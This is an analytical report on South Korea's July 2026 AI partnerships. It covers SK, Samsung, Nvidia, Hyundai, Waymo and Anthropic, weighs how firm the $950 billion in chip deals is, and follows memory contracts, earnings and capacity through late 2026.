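Hyundai wants the business mainly because US demand for electric cars has weakened since the federal tax credit ended, and robotaxis help fill the Georgia plant. Waymo gets a car that avoids the tariffs and political risks of Chinese suppliers such as Zeekr, which makes the body of Waymo's other new robotaxi, the Ojai. Morgan Stanley estimates that a finished Ojai costs about $125,000. The $50,000 figure for an Ioniq 5 isn't directly comparable because it probably leaves out Waymo's equipment.

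Hyundai and Muñoz have given different dates for the first deliveries. In August, Hyundai promised them for the fourth quarter. On October 1, Muñoz told reporters that they had begun "this quarter", according to iNews24. On November 17, he said supply would start in December (김, 2026, *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도*). He may have meant test cars in October and cars for the taxi service in December. Either way, the business was still very small when he said in September that it was already profitable.

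Muñoz also expects to export the cars, and Hyundai says robotaxi services could expand abroad from 2027. Europe would be a small market at first. Popa reports that the only EU-wide approval allows 1,500 fully automated cars of each type a year, though individual countries can approve more for their own roads.

The foundry plan benefits South Korea less than its inclusion among the government's physical AI projects suggests. Hyundai will assemble the cars in Georgia, largely from local parts, and Waymo will own the driving software. Hyundai will earn a manufacturer's profit and learn how to build cars that can safely drive themselves.

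It could use that experience at Motional, which competes with Waymo. Motional began offering paid driverless rides in Las Vegas in early December, using Ioniq 5s that customers order through Uber. It started with a handful of cars, according to Dnistran in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*.

### Samsung SDS and Anthropic

Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, signed a strategic partnership agreement with Anthropic on July 24, under which the two would look for Korean customers for Claude together. Samsung SDS says they will share marketing, help customers run trial projects, and invest jointly in new business. It gives no sum, sales target or length for the agreement.

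Samsung SDS will also train "Applied AI Engineers" to set up and run Claude for customers. If an insurance company wants Claude to draft replies to claims, for example, an engineer has to connect it to the company's records, limit it to the files it needs, and compare its drafts with past cases that experienced staff handled. Someone also has to keep checking the results once the system is in use. Many companies don't have employees who can do this, so they may need the engineers more than they need help buying Claude. Samsung SDS didn't say how many it would train.

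The partnership was furthest along inside Samsung. At the time of the announcement, Samsung SDS was already providing Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations, to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung companies. In the first weeks, Samsung SDS's own staff exchanged more than a million messages with Claude, and nearly half of active users adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These figures measure usage, not whether employees got more work done.

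The amounts are small compared with the chip deals. Even if every license cost $100 a month, 70,000 of them would bring in $84 million a year, about 0.2 percent of the average yearly value of Samsung's memorandum with Broadcom.

최 (2026), in *삼성SDS·앤트로픽, 전략적 파트너십…'클로드' 기반 엔터프라이즈 AI 사업 확대*, calls Samsung SDS the first Korean company to form a business partnership with Anthropic. That is hard to accept unless "business partnership" is defined narrowly. Anthropic (2026) had announced several Korean partnerships when it opened its Seoul office in June, along with a memorandum on AI safety with South Korea's science ministry. LG CNS, one of Samsung SDS's main competitors, had also agreed to bring Claude to LG's companies and to support other Korean customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG CNS Signs Agreement to Introduce Claude Enterprise*.

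Samsung SDS doesn't work exclusively with Anthropic either. It was already reselling ChatGPT Enterprise in January 2026, and in September it presented both OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, according to 최 (2026), *삼성SDS, AX·로봇까지…오픈AI·앤트로픽 손잡는다*. This should help customers, who can ask one supplier to compare the two, but Anthropic can't count on Samsung SDS to recommend Claude.

One concrete step followed the summit. On September 15, Samsung SDS announced that it had become the first Korean company in the "Select" tier of Anthropic's partner network (Lee, 2026, *Samsung SDS joins Anthropic's Claude Partner Network as Select-tier partner*). It could already supply Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock (강, 2026, *삼성SDS,앤트로픽 'CPN' 셀렉트 티어 파트너 획득…국내 최초*), so the new status widened an existing business.

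### Nvidia's laboratory at KAIST

On July 23, the day before the summit, Nvidia and KAIST, a leading public research university, launched a joint laboratory in Seoul. It will work on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by searching for information, running a program and checking the result. NVIDIA (2026) says the laboratory will also adapt the company's open Nemotron models to the Korean language and Korean industries.

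Nvidia values the collaboration at $300 million. It expects to contribute $50 million of computing a year for an initial five years, or $250 million of that total. The companies that run Nvidia-based cloud services in South Korea will provide the computers. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, $50 million would rent about 1,900 of them for a year. That is tiny compared with the planned data centers but a lot for one university laboratory.

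Nvidia didn't itemize the other $50 million. Some of it presumably goes to researchers, since the laboratory plans to fund at least 10 at KAIST each year and offer each an internship at Nvidia.

Nvidia also plans to hire outstanding Korean researchers full-time. Hyunwoo Kim, who heads the laboratory, hopes it will help South Korea attract and keep top AI scientists, but the internships could just as easily lead the best of them to jobs in California. The outcome depends largely on whether Nvidia lets the people it hires work in Seoul. Kim had not yet joined KAIST's faculty when Nvidia announced the laboratory, so research under him probably began after the launch.

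Nvidia is planning two more technology centers for research and training. One, with KAIST's mechanical engineering department, would focus on physical AI. The other, at Seoul National University, would cover a broader range of subjects, including foundation models and the use of AI in science. Nvidia gave no budget or opening date for either. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November, according to Nvidia, so his successor will have to decide how much to spend on them.

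## What the $950 billion counts and how it was received

Kim Yong-beom's $950 billion figure covers only chips. 헤럴드경제 reports that he added SK's $750 billion in planned memory sales to the $200 billion in business that Samsung and Broadcom hope to do, and presented the data centers as a separate result. The total therefore leaves out Naver's $10 billion, the robots, the self-driving cars and Samsung SDS's work with Anthropic.

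Most of the $950 billion is money that foreign customers would pay to Korean companies, but some reports give nearly the opposite impression. The headline of Brandsit's *South Korea is investing $950 billion in AI* presents the sales as Korean spending, although the article explains that the sum isn't a one-off expenditure and that some of the agreements are letters of intent. 김 (2026), in *김용범 "한미 빅테크 1375조 반도체 동맹"...삼성·SK, 글로벌 초대형 협력*, describes Korean technology combining with Big Tech's capital, which sounds like American investment in South Korea. 유 spreads the total over chips, data centers and physical AI. MLex's *South Korea secures nearly $1tr in AI partnerships* names Anthropic as one of the package's anchors, though none of Anthropic's agreements has a published value. Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, also uses the word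 "partnerships", which is vague but doesn't misstate the direction of the money.

Adding July's 1,375 trillion won to June's 4,700 trillion would count some of the same money twice, once when Samsung and SK earn it and again when they spend it. June's total is planned spending on the three megaprojects, and the two companies would pay for much of it out of chip sales.

### Why the two SK figures don't fit together

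The presidential office describes SK's $750 billion as memory. NVIDIA describes its own share, "$500-billion-plus", as ranging from data center construction to memory supply. On these descriptions, the two figures count different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that Microsoft and the rest will buy $250 billion of memory.

SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts would cost between $84 billion and $97 billion, based on estimates from the government and SK Telecom. The table uses $90 billion and treats Nvidia's figure as exactly $500 billion.

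| | If the $750 billion is all memory | If it includes SK Telecom's data center |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for Nvidia | $410 billion | $410 billion |
| Memory for other buyers | $340 billion | Up to $250 billion |
| Data center with Nvidia | Outside the total | $90 billion |
| Chip business within the $950 billion | $950 billion | Up to $860 billion |

The second column is probably closer to the truth, despite the official description. Edaily's breakdown includes all of Nvidia's $500 billion and counts Anthropic, whose agreement with SK was about a data center, among the other partners. Asiae's *Samsung and SK Report a Surge in Chip Requests* likewise puts SK's cooperation with big technology companies at $750 billion, without limiting it to memory. If these reports are right, the government's total for chip sales includes at least one large project in which a Korean company is the customer.

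Even the $410 billion for Nvidia could be too high because, as Converge Digest points out, the companies' figure may also cover research and other commitments. According to Tom's Hardware, the figure is best understood as all the business the partners expect to do over several years. That could include revenue for suppliers of cooling, power and networking equipment, and perhaps data centers beyond the first 2 gigawatts. Kim's figure covers five years and Nvidia gave no end date, so the two figures may also cover different periods.

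### Is the money going in a circle?

According to 郑 (2026), in *英伟达与韩国SK集团达成5000亿美元合作*, Korean companies buy Nvidia's products and Nvidia buys Korean memory. SK Group would do both, with SK hynix selling the memory and SK Telecom buying systems that contain it.

This looks circular. Two companies that buy from each other can both report rising sales even if little money comes in from anyone else, and each can cite the other's order as proof of demand. Adding the sales together also counts some goods twice. If SK hynix sells Nvidia $20 of memory, and Nvidia sells SK Telecom a system containing that memory for $100, the sales total $120 even though the system's price already includes the memory.

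One reply is that each side buys something it needs and can't make. Nvidia doesn't manufacture memory, and SK Telecom has no accelerator of its own that could replace Vera Rubin. The sizes of the two purchases support this. If memory makes up about 35 percent of the cost of AI infrastructure, as Bank of America's Vivek Arya estimates, SK Telecom's $90 billion data center would contain roughly $30 billion of it. Even if SK hynix supplied all of that memory, it would be less than 8 percent of the $410 billion of memory that Nvidia might buy. The rest would go into systems for customers outside SK Group.

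The arrangement would be more worrying if Nvidia were paying for SK Telecom's purchases. SK Telecom hopes for investment from Nvidia, but neither company has announced any. Nvidia plans to invest in Naver, which buys its GPUs, so the criticism applies more to that deal. But Nvidia's $1 billion is small compared with Brookfield's $9 billion, and Naver's project isn't part of the $950 billion.

A greater danger is that every deal depends on the same final customers. If people and businesses pay less for AI than the industry expects, Nvidia will need less memory, SK Telecom will need fewer systems and Anthropic will need less space in Korean data centers. SK Telecom's stake in Anthropic would probably lose value at the same time. Both sides of the partnership would shrink together, so they would do little to protect SK from a slump.

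### What the companies had signed

*韓, 빅테크와 9500억달러 'AI 동맹'…외신 "AI 인프라 확산 신호탄* (신, 2026) counts six agreements signed at the summit. The table covers these and the main plans that officials and companies presented alongside them, as they stood in July 2026, before Naver and Brookfield signed their full contract.

| Agreement | Legal status in July 2026 | In the $950 billion? | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
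| SK Group and Nvidia | Letters of intent | Yes, though the data center is in doubt | Memory volumes and prices, length, split of the sum, number of GPUs |
| Samsung and Broadcom | Memorandum of understanding | Yes | Volumes, prices, split between memory and foundry work |
| SK hynix and Microsoft | Agreement to pursue long-term supply; one report called it a supply agreement | Presumably | Value, volumes, prices, length |
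| SK Telecom and Anthropic | Memorandum or letter of intent, depending on the report | Not officially | Who would invest, how much and where |
| SK Telecom and AWS | Talks | Not officially | Value, sites, dates |
| Naver and Nvidia | Planned share purchase, conditional on other financing | No | Terms of a possible joint data center business |
| Naver and Brookfield | Nonbinding term sheet | No | Final financing terms |
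| Hyundai and Nvidia: GPUs | Supply agreement | No | Price and delivery schedule |
| Hyundai and Nvidia: robot platform | Plan for joint development | No | Types and number of robots, prices, dates |
| Hyundai and Waymo | Partnership dating from 2024 | No | Size of any firm order |
| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | Strategic partnership agreement | No | Value and length |

Letters of intent account for more than half of the $950 billion, and a memorandum accounts for another fifth. No published document gives a value for the rest. The total excludes all the agreements whose names suggest the firmest commitments, such as Hyundai's GPU agreement.

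Asiae makes a similar point about the two biggest deals, noting that it is unclear whether either guarantees a minimum quantity or price.

### The political argument in Seoul

The government argued that the deals turned a national plan into business. Han Byung-do, acting leader of the ruling Democratic Party, told a party meeting on July 27 that the visit was a "shining achievement" of practical diplomacy. He cited the $200 billion and the $750 billion as proof that Lee had connected his vision for AI to specific investment and cooperation, according to Pressian, a Korean news site. Lee's aide Ha Joon-kyung compared the government's work in bringing companies together and laying the national groundwork to priming a pump, 최 reports.

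The timing of the visit favored the government. *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (Cherney and Yang, 2026) describes demand for chips and computing as outpacing supply and pushing technology companies toward South Korea's chipmakers. The $950 billion total also seemed to give the government an answer to people who asked who would buy the output of all the plants in the June plan. At 1,375 trillion won, the total is about 1.7 times the cost of the four plants planned for the southwest.

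But it is weak evidence for those four plants. The five years in Kim's briefing end around 2031, about the earliest the new complex might be ready. Asiae reports that the government had chosen Gwangju's military airport as the site for a chip cluster but hadn't settled the construction schedule, power or water. The plants there would therefore make few, if any, of the chips in the $950 billion. To justify the southwestern plants, the government needs customers who will still want more memory in the 2030s, and none of the summit agreements, as published, extends that far.

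The opposition mostly attacked the trip. On July 25 Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the People Power Party, asked why Lee had gone all the way to San Francisco to state the obvious when he couldn't even handle the tariff negotiations properly (Pressian, 2026). Two days later the party's floor leader, Jung Jeom-sik, accused Lee of coercing companies and stealing credit for their achievements. He said the government could have made the same announcements in Seoul without taking busy chairmen abroad for a "bottled-beer party", and dismissed the declaration as another image-making show.

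Jung's charge about credit has some merit for the memory deals, which were under discussion well before the trip. His charge of arm-twisting is harder to believe here, since SK hynix and Samsung hardly needed forcing to meet their largest customers during a shortage. In the remarks Pressian quotes, Jung also accepted that the chip companies had achieved something, and he didn't question the $950 billion. Han replied to the opposition's earlier criticism that there should be no ruling or opposition party where the national interest is concerned, which avoids the question of how much of the total was new.

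### Doubts in the chip industry

Kim Yongseok, a professor at Gachon University's semiconductor college, told Asiae that the announcement was "more of a recap" of known plans than something new. He thought it would matter only if the plans led to investments and orders.

The same article reports that some analysts suspected the figures merely confirmed supply customers had already contracted for, while others saw the partnerships as concepts without confirmed orders. If the first group is right, much of the money is secure but was committed before the announcement. If the second is right, the plans are new but may not lead to orders.

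Both could be partly right about different years. If Nvidia did sign the reported two-year supply contract in June, its purchases until 2028 were already fairly firm, and the new part of the $950 billion is also the least certain.

Professor Kim expects the real test around 2028, midway through the five-year period. By then, he says, it should be possible to judge whether companies selling AI services can earn back their investments and whether the big cloud companies have found a lasting way to make money from AI. If the results are poor, customers with letters of intent could buy less from then on, while those with enforceable contracts would have to negotiate any reduction.

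Asiae also reports concern about oversupply, since Samsung and SK hynix are expanding at the same time as Chinese memory makers. Even if demand for AI keeps growing, oversupply could lower prices, so the companies could reach $950 billion of sales and still disappoint their shareholders. For example, if a unit of memory cost SK hynix $40 to make and its price fell from $100 to $60, the company could still bring in $100 by selling two-thirds more units, but its profit would drop from $60 to about $33.

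Judging by the review in 신, foreign coverage was generally about the scale of the deals and South Korea's place in the supply chain. The review's headline quotes the foreign press as calling the summit a signal that AI infrastructure was spreading.

### Share prices before and after the summit

Investors had reacted badly to an earlier announcement of huge investments. When Lee presented the three megaprojects on June 29, Samsung's shares fell by nearly 5 percent and SK hynix's also fell, amid worries about oversupply, Dina reports.

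Memory stocks fell again in mid-July. On July 16, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that Samsung and SK hynix shares had dropped sharply after multiplying in value earlier in the year. It attributed the drop to higher interest rates, which were putting pressure on expensive technology shares, and to investors' worries that the memory market was about to peak. The same day, it reported that Micron's market value had fallen below $1 trillion. Prices were volatile, however, and a day earlier Yicai had reported a big rise in SK hynix's shares.

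By July 22, two days before the summit, the Korean memory makers' shares were recovering. Yicai linked the recovery to Chey Tae-won's upcoming meeting with Jensen Huang and to rising HBM prices. Investors may therefore have priced in some of the good news from San Francisco before Kim announced his total.

Kim spoke on a Friday evening in California, when it was already Saturday in Seoul, so Korean investors couldn't trade on the announcement until Monday, July 27. Samsung, SK hynix and the big American technology companies began reporting their second-quarter results that week. Investors would normally learn far more from the actual sales, profits and spending plans in those results than from a letter of intent, so share prices in late July and early August are a poor guide to how they judged the $950 billion.

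### Comparing South Korea with Japan

In July, the German newspaper Handelsblatt compared South Korea's spending with Japan's and put the Korean figure at €2.4 trillion. Japan's government had presented a plan on June 19 for 370 trillion yen of public and private investment by fiscal 2040. Ahn Kwang-seop, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, cites Nikkei and NHK reports for this figure in his June 2026 column, *소버린AI는?...'모델'보다 '공급망'을 봐야*, and converts it to about 3,500 trillion won. At the exchange rate implied by Handelsblatt's Korean figure, that is about €2 trillion. South Korea's plan would be a fifth larger than Japan's, though its economy is less than half the size.

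Japan's 370 trillion yen combines public and private investment across 17 strategic fields. South Korea's €2.4 trillion is company money from Samsung's and SK's long-term plans, and roughly three-quarters of it is for chips, most of which would go to customers abroad. Neither figure measures spending on sovereign AI, and comparing them is of little use for estimating what either government will pay.

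The comparison changes when it is limited to sovereign AI. Japan's sovereign AI investment is the second largest in the world, according to the headline of *"AI 뒤처졌다" 인정한 일본…소버린 AI 투자 규모 세계 2위* (김, 2026). The article reports that Japan has acknowledged falling behind in AI and is investing heavily in its own models and computing, with a focus on manufacturing and robots. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, nevertheless calls South Korea the clear leader in sovereign AI. The two judgments may be compatible, because a country can spend less than another and still train better models.

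South Korea's public spending on AI is rising quickly. In early November, Lee said the government would put 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) into AI, chips and data centers in 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*. That would nearly double its spending on AI. A further 4.7 trillion won would go to a Korean AI model. On December 2, the National Assembly approved a 29.7 trillion won science ministry budget for 2027, and 김 (2026), in *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, puts the AI budget at a record 9.4 trillion won. The 21.3 trillion won figure is larger partly because it also covers chips and data centers. The $950 billion averages about 275 trillion won a year, nearly 60 times the sum for the Korean model.

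### Can AI be "sovereign" on American chips and models?

Kan and colleagues conclude that the only full solution to the risk of losing access to the best American models is for a country to train a model from scratch and run it on GPUs it owns. They write that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and delayed some of OpenAI's models, and they think it plausible that both companies will eventually stop selling outside access to their most capable models. Downloadable models only partly reduce the risk, because their licenses are getting stricter and a developer that publishes its model today may keep the next one to itself. A country that relied on such models could end up a year behind with no way to catch up.

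A South Korean project tries to do the first part. In June 2025, the government announced a contest to build a Korean foundation model. Fifteen groups entered, and in August it chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It rented about 3,000 GPUs' worth of computing from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three groups, and spent about $45 million on data. Judges would compare the models about every six months, eliminate the weakest and give its resources to the others until two remained.

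The rules were strict about where a model came from. After the first round, the government disqualified Naver because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. Naver said it had its own versions and could swap them in at any time, but the government refused to let it back in. The startup Motif Technologies took the open place. The remaining four teams published new models in July 2026, and the next round, in August, eliminated what Kan and colleagues consider the best open model from outside China.

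The contest had a total budget of about $350 million, which they call a rounding error beside what American developers spend. The 4.7 trillion won for 2027 would be about ten times as much. The contest's rules are odd given the July agreements. Naver lost its place over a few Chinese components, while the country's largest data centers are to run almost entirely on American processors, and some may mainly serve American customers.

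A reasonable defense of this is that sovereignty depends on how quickly a foreign company or government could take something away. If a Korean business uses Claude over the internet, Anthropic or Washington can cut it off the same day. If it downloads a foreign model, it can keep using that version permanently but may not get the next one. A GPU in Sejong also keeps working if relations turn bad, though its owner may struggle to get repairs, software updates or a newer GPU. By this test, a Korean model trained on Nvidia's GPUs is much more sovereign than an imported model, but less so than one trained on Korean chips.

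The July agreements vary widely by the same test, and "sovereign AI" does not accurately describe all of them. A data center that Korean developers can use adds to the country's independence even if Nvidia supplies everything in it. A gigawatt of data center capacity rented to Anthropic brings jobs, rent and perhaps some legal influence, since the building is in South Korea, but Anthropic would decide what runs there. Samsung SDS's sale of Claude licenses may make companies more productive, but it also makes them more dependent on an American supplier.

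Ahn argues instead that questions about sovereign AI should focus on the supply chain more than the model, and he was more interested in where the money in Japan's plan was going than in the amount. South Korea has a strong position in the supply chain because American AI companies can't easily replace its memory chips. But South Korea also depends on those companies. If it ever withheld memory to get access to a model, SK hynix would lose its biggest customers, and the government would lose the tax revenue that is supposed to pay for much of its AI policy.

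Nvidia gains under either standard. If each country trains its own model instead of sharing a few American ones, each has to buy its own GPUs, which helps explain why Kan and colleagues call Nvidia the largest supporter of sovereign AI. They are less sure that South Korea's ambitions suit the shareholders of Samsung and SK hynix. Shareholders and the government are likely to disagree, for example, about how to use the profits from the memory boom. Shareholders may prefer dividends and cautious expansion, while the government wants to use the profits to develop new regions, build data centers and make South Korea one of the top three countries in AI.

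## Chip contracts, earnings and capacity, August to December 2026

By early December 2026, SK hynix and Samsung had signed long-term contracts for a large part of their future memory output, but neither had announced a definitive contract for the sales planned in July. Some of the July business may already be under contract, but outsiders can only estimate how much because the two companies don't name their long-term customers.

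### What SK hynix and Samsung have signed

SK hynix said on its October 28 earnings call that its contracts usually run for five years and that some customers want longer ones (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). The price follows the market within a range that SK hynix agrees with each customer. Customers also pay deposits, though the company didn't say how much.

These terms resemble Micron's. A price range normally includes a ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that SK hynix had dropped its ceiling. But terms differ between customers and products, so the report may be right about some contracts.

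The contracts cover more than half of SK hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) describes all 14 customers as cloud companies, which would exclude Nvidia. But 권 quotes SK hynix as saying that the 14 include cloud companies, so Nvidia could be one of the others.

SK hynix also said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, as 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report. That claim counts orders still under negotiation as well as signed ones. Customers who are still negotiating may not sign, so "more than half" is the safer figure, but SK hynix gave it for only two years.

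Samsung had signed contracts with 10 large customers by October 29 and was negotiating with 10 more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. They include makers of phones, cars and network equipment as well as data center operators. Samsung wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity. Broadcom could be in either group.

The clearest progress was on HBM for 2027. Samsung and SK hynix both said they had finished negotiating the year's volumes and prices, and Samsung said it had got the prices it wanted. Nvidia seems almost certain to buy HBM from SK hynix in 2027, and Broadcom from Samsung, so both buyers have presumably agreed on volumes and prices. That would make one year of the five-year plans fairly firm, at least for HBM.

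Accounts of the two October calls don't mention the $750 billion or the memorandum with Broadcom. The companies don't seem to have confirmed or revised the July sums.

### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Nvidia's disclosed commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in late July, mainly because of memory, according to 권 (2026) in *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져*. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, links the total mostly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

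The San Francisco summit took place in the last days of that quarter. A letter of intent that doesn't oblige anyone to buy wouldn't normally count as a purchase commitment, so the increase probably came from contracts Nvidia had been negotiating for some time. The two-year supply contract it reportedly signed with SK hynix in June may be one of them.

By October 25, the total had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) also gives a larger figure of $540 billion, which includes commitments to customers.

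It is unclear how much of the latest increase was for memory. When Nvidia announced expanded supply agreements in November, it named companies that make chip substrates, package chips, produce wafers or assemble systems. They included Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a sister company of Samsung Electronics, but no memory maker.

Even the full $390 billion is less than the roughly $410 billion of memory that Nvidia might buy from SK hynix alone under the July plan, so Nvidia can't have committed to buying all of that memory. As a rough guess, if memory made up three-quarters of the $390 billion and SK hynix supplied half of that memory, Nvidia's firm orders with SK hynix would be about $146 billion, or 36 percent of the $410 billion.

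The plan is also ambitious relative to Nvidia's costs. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so its products cost it about $29 billion, or $117 billion a year at that rate. Buying $82 billion of memory a year from SK hynix would take 70 percent of that annual cost, leaving far too little for processors, packaging and other companies' memory.

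The plan makes sense only if Nvidia keeps growing fast. In August, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would rise by about 70 percent in its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027, and Jensen Huang said demand was much greater than that. Shilov reports that Nvidia raised the forecast in November.

### The July sums compared with revenue

SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue for all of 2025. Samsung's revenue for the same quarter was 195.3 trillion won, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). That was more than its revenue for the second half of 2025, which was 86.1 trillion won in the third quarter (Samsung, 2025) and, based on company guidance, about 93 trillion in the fourth (Samsung, 2026).

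The table converts the July plans at 1,330 won to the dollar, roughly the rate in late October. Samsung's 2025 figure is twice its revenue for the second half of that year.

| | SK Group's planned memory sales | Samsung's plan with Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Planned average per year | $150 billion (200 trillion won) | $40 billion (53 trillion won) |
| Seller's revenue at the 2025 rate | 97 trillion won | About 358 trillion won |
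| Plan as a share of that | 206% | 15% |
| Seller's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | 418 trillion won | 781 trillion won |
| Plan as a share of that | 48% | 7% |

SK's plan for $150 billion a year would have looked unrealistic in 2025, but it is less than half of SK hynix's current sales. If the long-term contracts cover half of SK hynix's capacity and prices stay at their third-quarter level, the contracts would bring in about $157 billion a year. The similar totals don't prove that the contracts and the July plan are the same business, but SK hynix could reach $150 billion a year without finding many new customers.

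Samsung's plan is small compared with its total revenue, which includes phones and appliances. Its memory business earned 140.7 trillion won in revenue in the third quarter. If 90 to 95 percent of Broadcom's spending went to memory, as JPMorgan estimates, that memory spending would equal about 9 percent of Samsung's memory sales at the current rate.

The won has also risen since July, when Kim Yong-beom converted the $950 billion at 1,447 won to the dollar. At 1,330, the total is worth about 1,264 trillion won, 111 trillion less than he announced. The companies will pay much of the cost of their new plants in won, so the same dollar sales now cover less of it.

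### If memory prices halve

Suppose SK hynix sells 10 billion gigabytes of memory a year under the July plan. At $15 a gigabyte, it receives $150 billion a year, or $750 billion over five years. If the price halves to $7.50 after the second year, it receives $150 billion in each of the first two years and $75 billion in each of the last three, or $525 billion in total for the same amount of memory.

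A price floor of $10 would recover some of the difference. SK hynix would receive $100 billion in each of the last three years, and the total would be $600 billion.

Profit would fall faster than revenue. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter, so a gigabyte that sells for $15 would cost it about $3, including research and other operating expenses. Halving the price would cut its profit per gigabyte from $12 to $4.50, or by more than 60 percent. SK hynix would still be very profitable, but it would have much less money for new plants than the July total suggests.

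### Which plants can supply the chips

| Plant | Company | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | SK hynix | Due to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| First Yongin plant | SK hynix | First cleanroom due in February 2027, with output to rise during the year |
| M17, Cheongju | SK hynix | Building work moved forward, but no published opening date |
| First plant in Taylor, Texas | Samsung | Cleanroom running and equipment arriving |

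M15X matters most in the short term because SK hynix is using it to make more HBM4. The company expected HBM4 to outsell HBM3e in the fourth quarter of 2026. It also told investors that its HBM4 yields were better than planned, after the delays earlier in the year.

SK hynix could deliver its part of the July plan from its existing plants if prices stayed high. At third-quarter prices, it sells roughly $240 billion of DRAM a year, assuming DRAM still brings in about 77 percent of its revenue. Its part of the plan would take up a little over 60 percent of those sales.

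If prices halved, SK hynix's entire current output would bring in only $120 billion a year, too little to meet the July agreements even if every chip went to those customers. The first Yongin plant could make up the difference. If it raises capacity by 60 percent by 2030, as the analyst quoted by Morningstar expects, SK hynix could sell about $190 billion of DRAM a year at the lower prices, and nearly four-fifths of it would have to go to the July customers.

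SK hynix can probably make enough chips within five years, unless prices collapse before Yongin is producing much. The four plants planned for the southwest would open too late to help.

Samsung has plenty of memory output for Broadcom overall, but less spare capacity in its foundry business. The company expects demand for its 8-nanometer and more advanced processes to exceed its capacity. It also expects to win more than twice as many 2-nanometer projects in 2026 as in 2025. Broadcom's chips would need some of the same capacity as those projects, so Samsung may well have to make them in a new factory such as Taylor. It hasn't said where it would make them. It is considering further plants for foundry customers but has given no location or schedule.

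Samsung doesn't publish separate profits for its foundry and chip design businesses, but analysts believe both are still losing money. A foundry can make a loss even when its production lines are full.

The two companies have enough money to build faster. Samsung planned to invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026, including 76.8 trillion in chips. That is less than its operating profit of 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter alone. It is also only a little over half of the average yearly chip investment in Samsung's plan through 2040, so the company would have to spend much more in later years to meet it.

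SK hynix had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt at the end of September (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). Nam reports that it plans to increase investment considerably in 2027, but also to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. The amount going to shareholders is two-thirds of the estimated cost of the first Yongin plant, so SK hynix evidently doesn't think lack of money limits its output.

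### Memory prices in late 2026

Memory prices kept rising after the summit. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that they had risen more than the company expected and could rise again in 2027. In November, Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would fall to 71 to 72 percent in the next quarter, and more expensive memory is probably one reason.

SK hynix's results also suggest rising prices. Its revenue grew by 32 percent between the second and third quarters, and its operating profit grew by 38 percent. About 90 percent of the extra revenue became operating profit. Making many more chips would have added more to its costs, so most of the growth must have come from higher prices and a shift toward more expensive products.

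Forecasts of how long the shortage will last vary by several years. *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung* (Fortune, 2026) reports that supply should lag behind demand through 2027. Samsung expects the market to stay tight in 2028, based on the views of several market research firms. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts, especially during negotiations over five-year contracts.

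### The case for a lasting shortage

Demand was still growing much faster than memory makers could build plants. SK hynix's chief financial officer told investors that cloud companies' capital spending would rise by more than 60 percent in 2027, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). He expected the amount of DRAM demanded to grow by around 25 percent that year.

New factories also add less memory than they used to. Samsung said that the chips in HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, would be larger and need more layers of metal wiring. If a chip's area grows by 20 percent, a wafer holds about 17 percent fewer chips. Each extra layer also takes up machine time that could have been used on another wafer. When investors asked about oversupply, SK hynix similarly said that more plants would not necessarily mean more supply.

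This argument is convincing for 2027. Both companies have sold all their HBM for that year, and a plant not yet started can't open in time to change the market. The argument becomes much weaker toward 2030, when the plants started during the boom will be running.

### The case for a glut

Orders in a shortage can exaggerate what customers need. SK hynix said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, but a buyer who needs 100 units and expects each supplier to deliver only half may ask two suppliers for 100 each. Once supply improves, the buyer cancels the excess and demand appears to drop. Deposits discourage this, so the signed contracts deserve more weight than the requests.

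Some customers also want HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12, which hold less memory. Chinese media have named Nvidia as one of them. SK hynix argues that this shows how severe the shortage is, because customers are trying to build more accelerators from a limited supply. For instance, 1,200 memory chips make 100 stacks of 12 layers or 150 stacks of 8.

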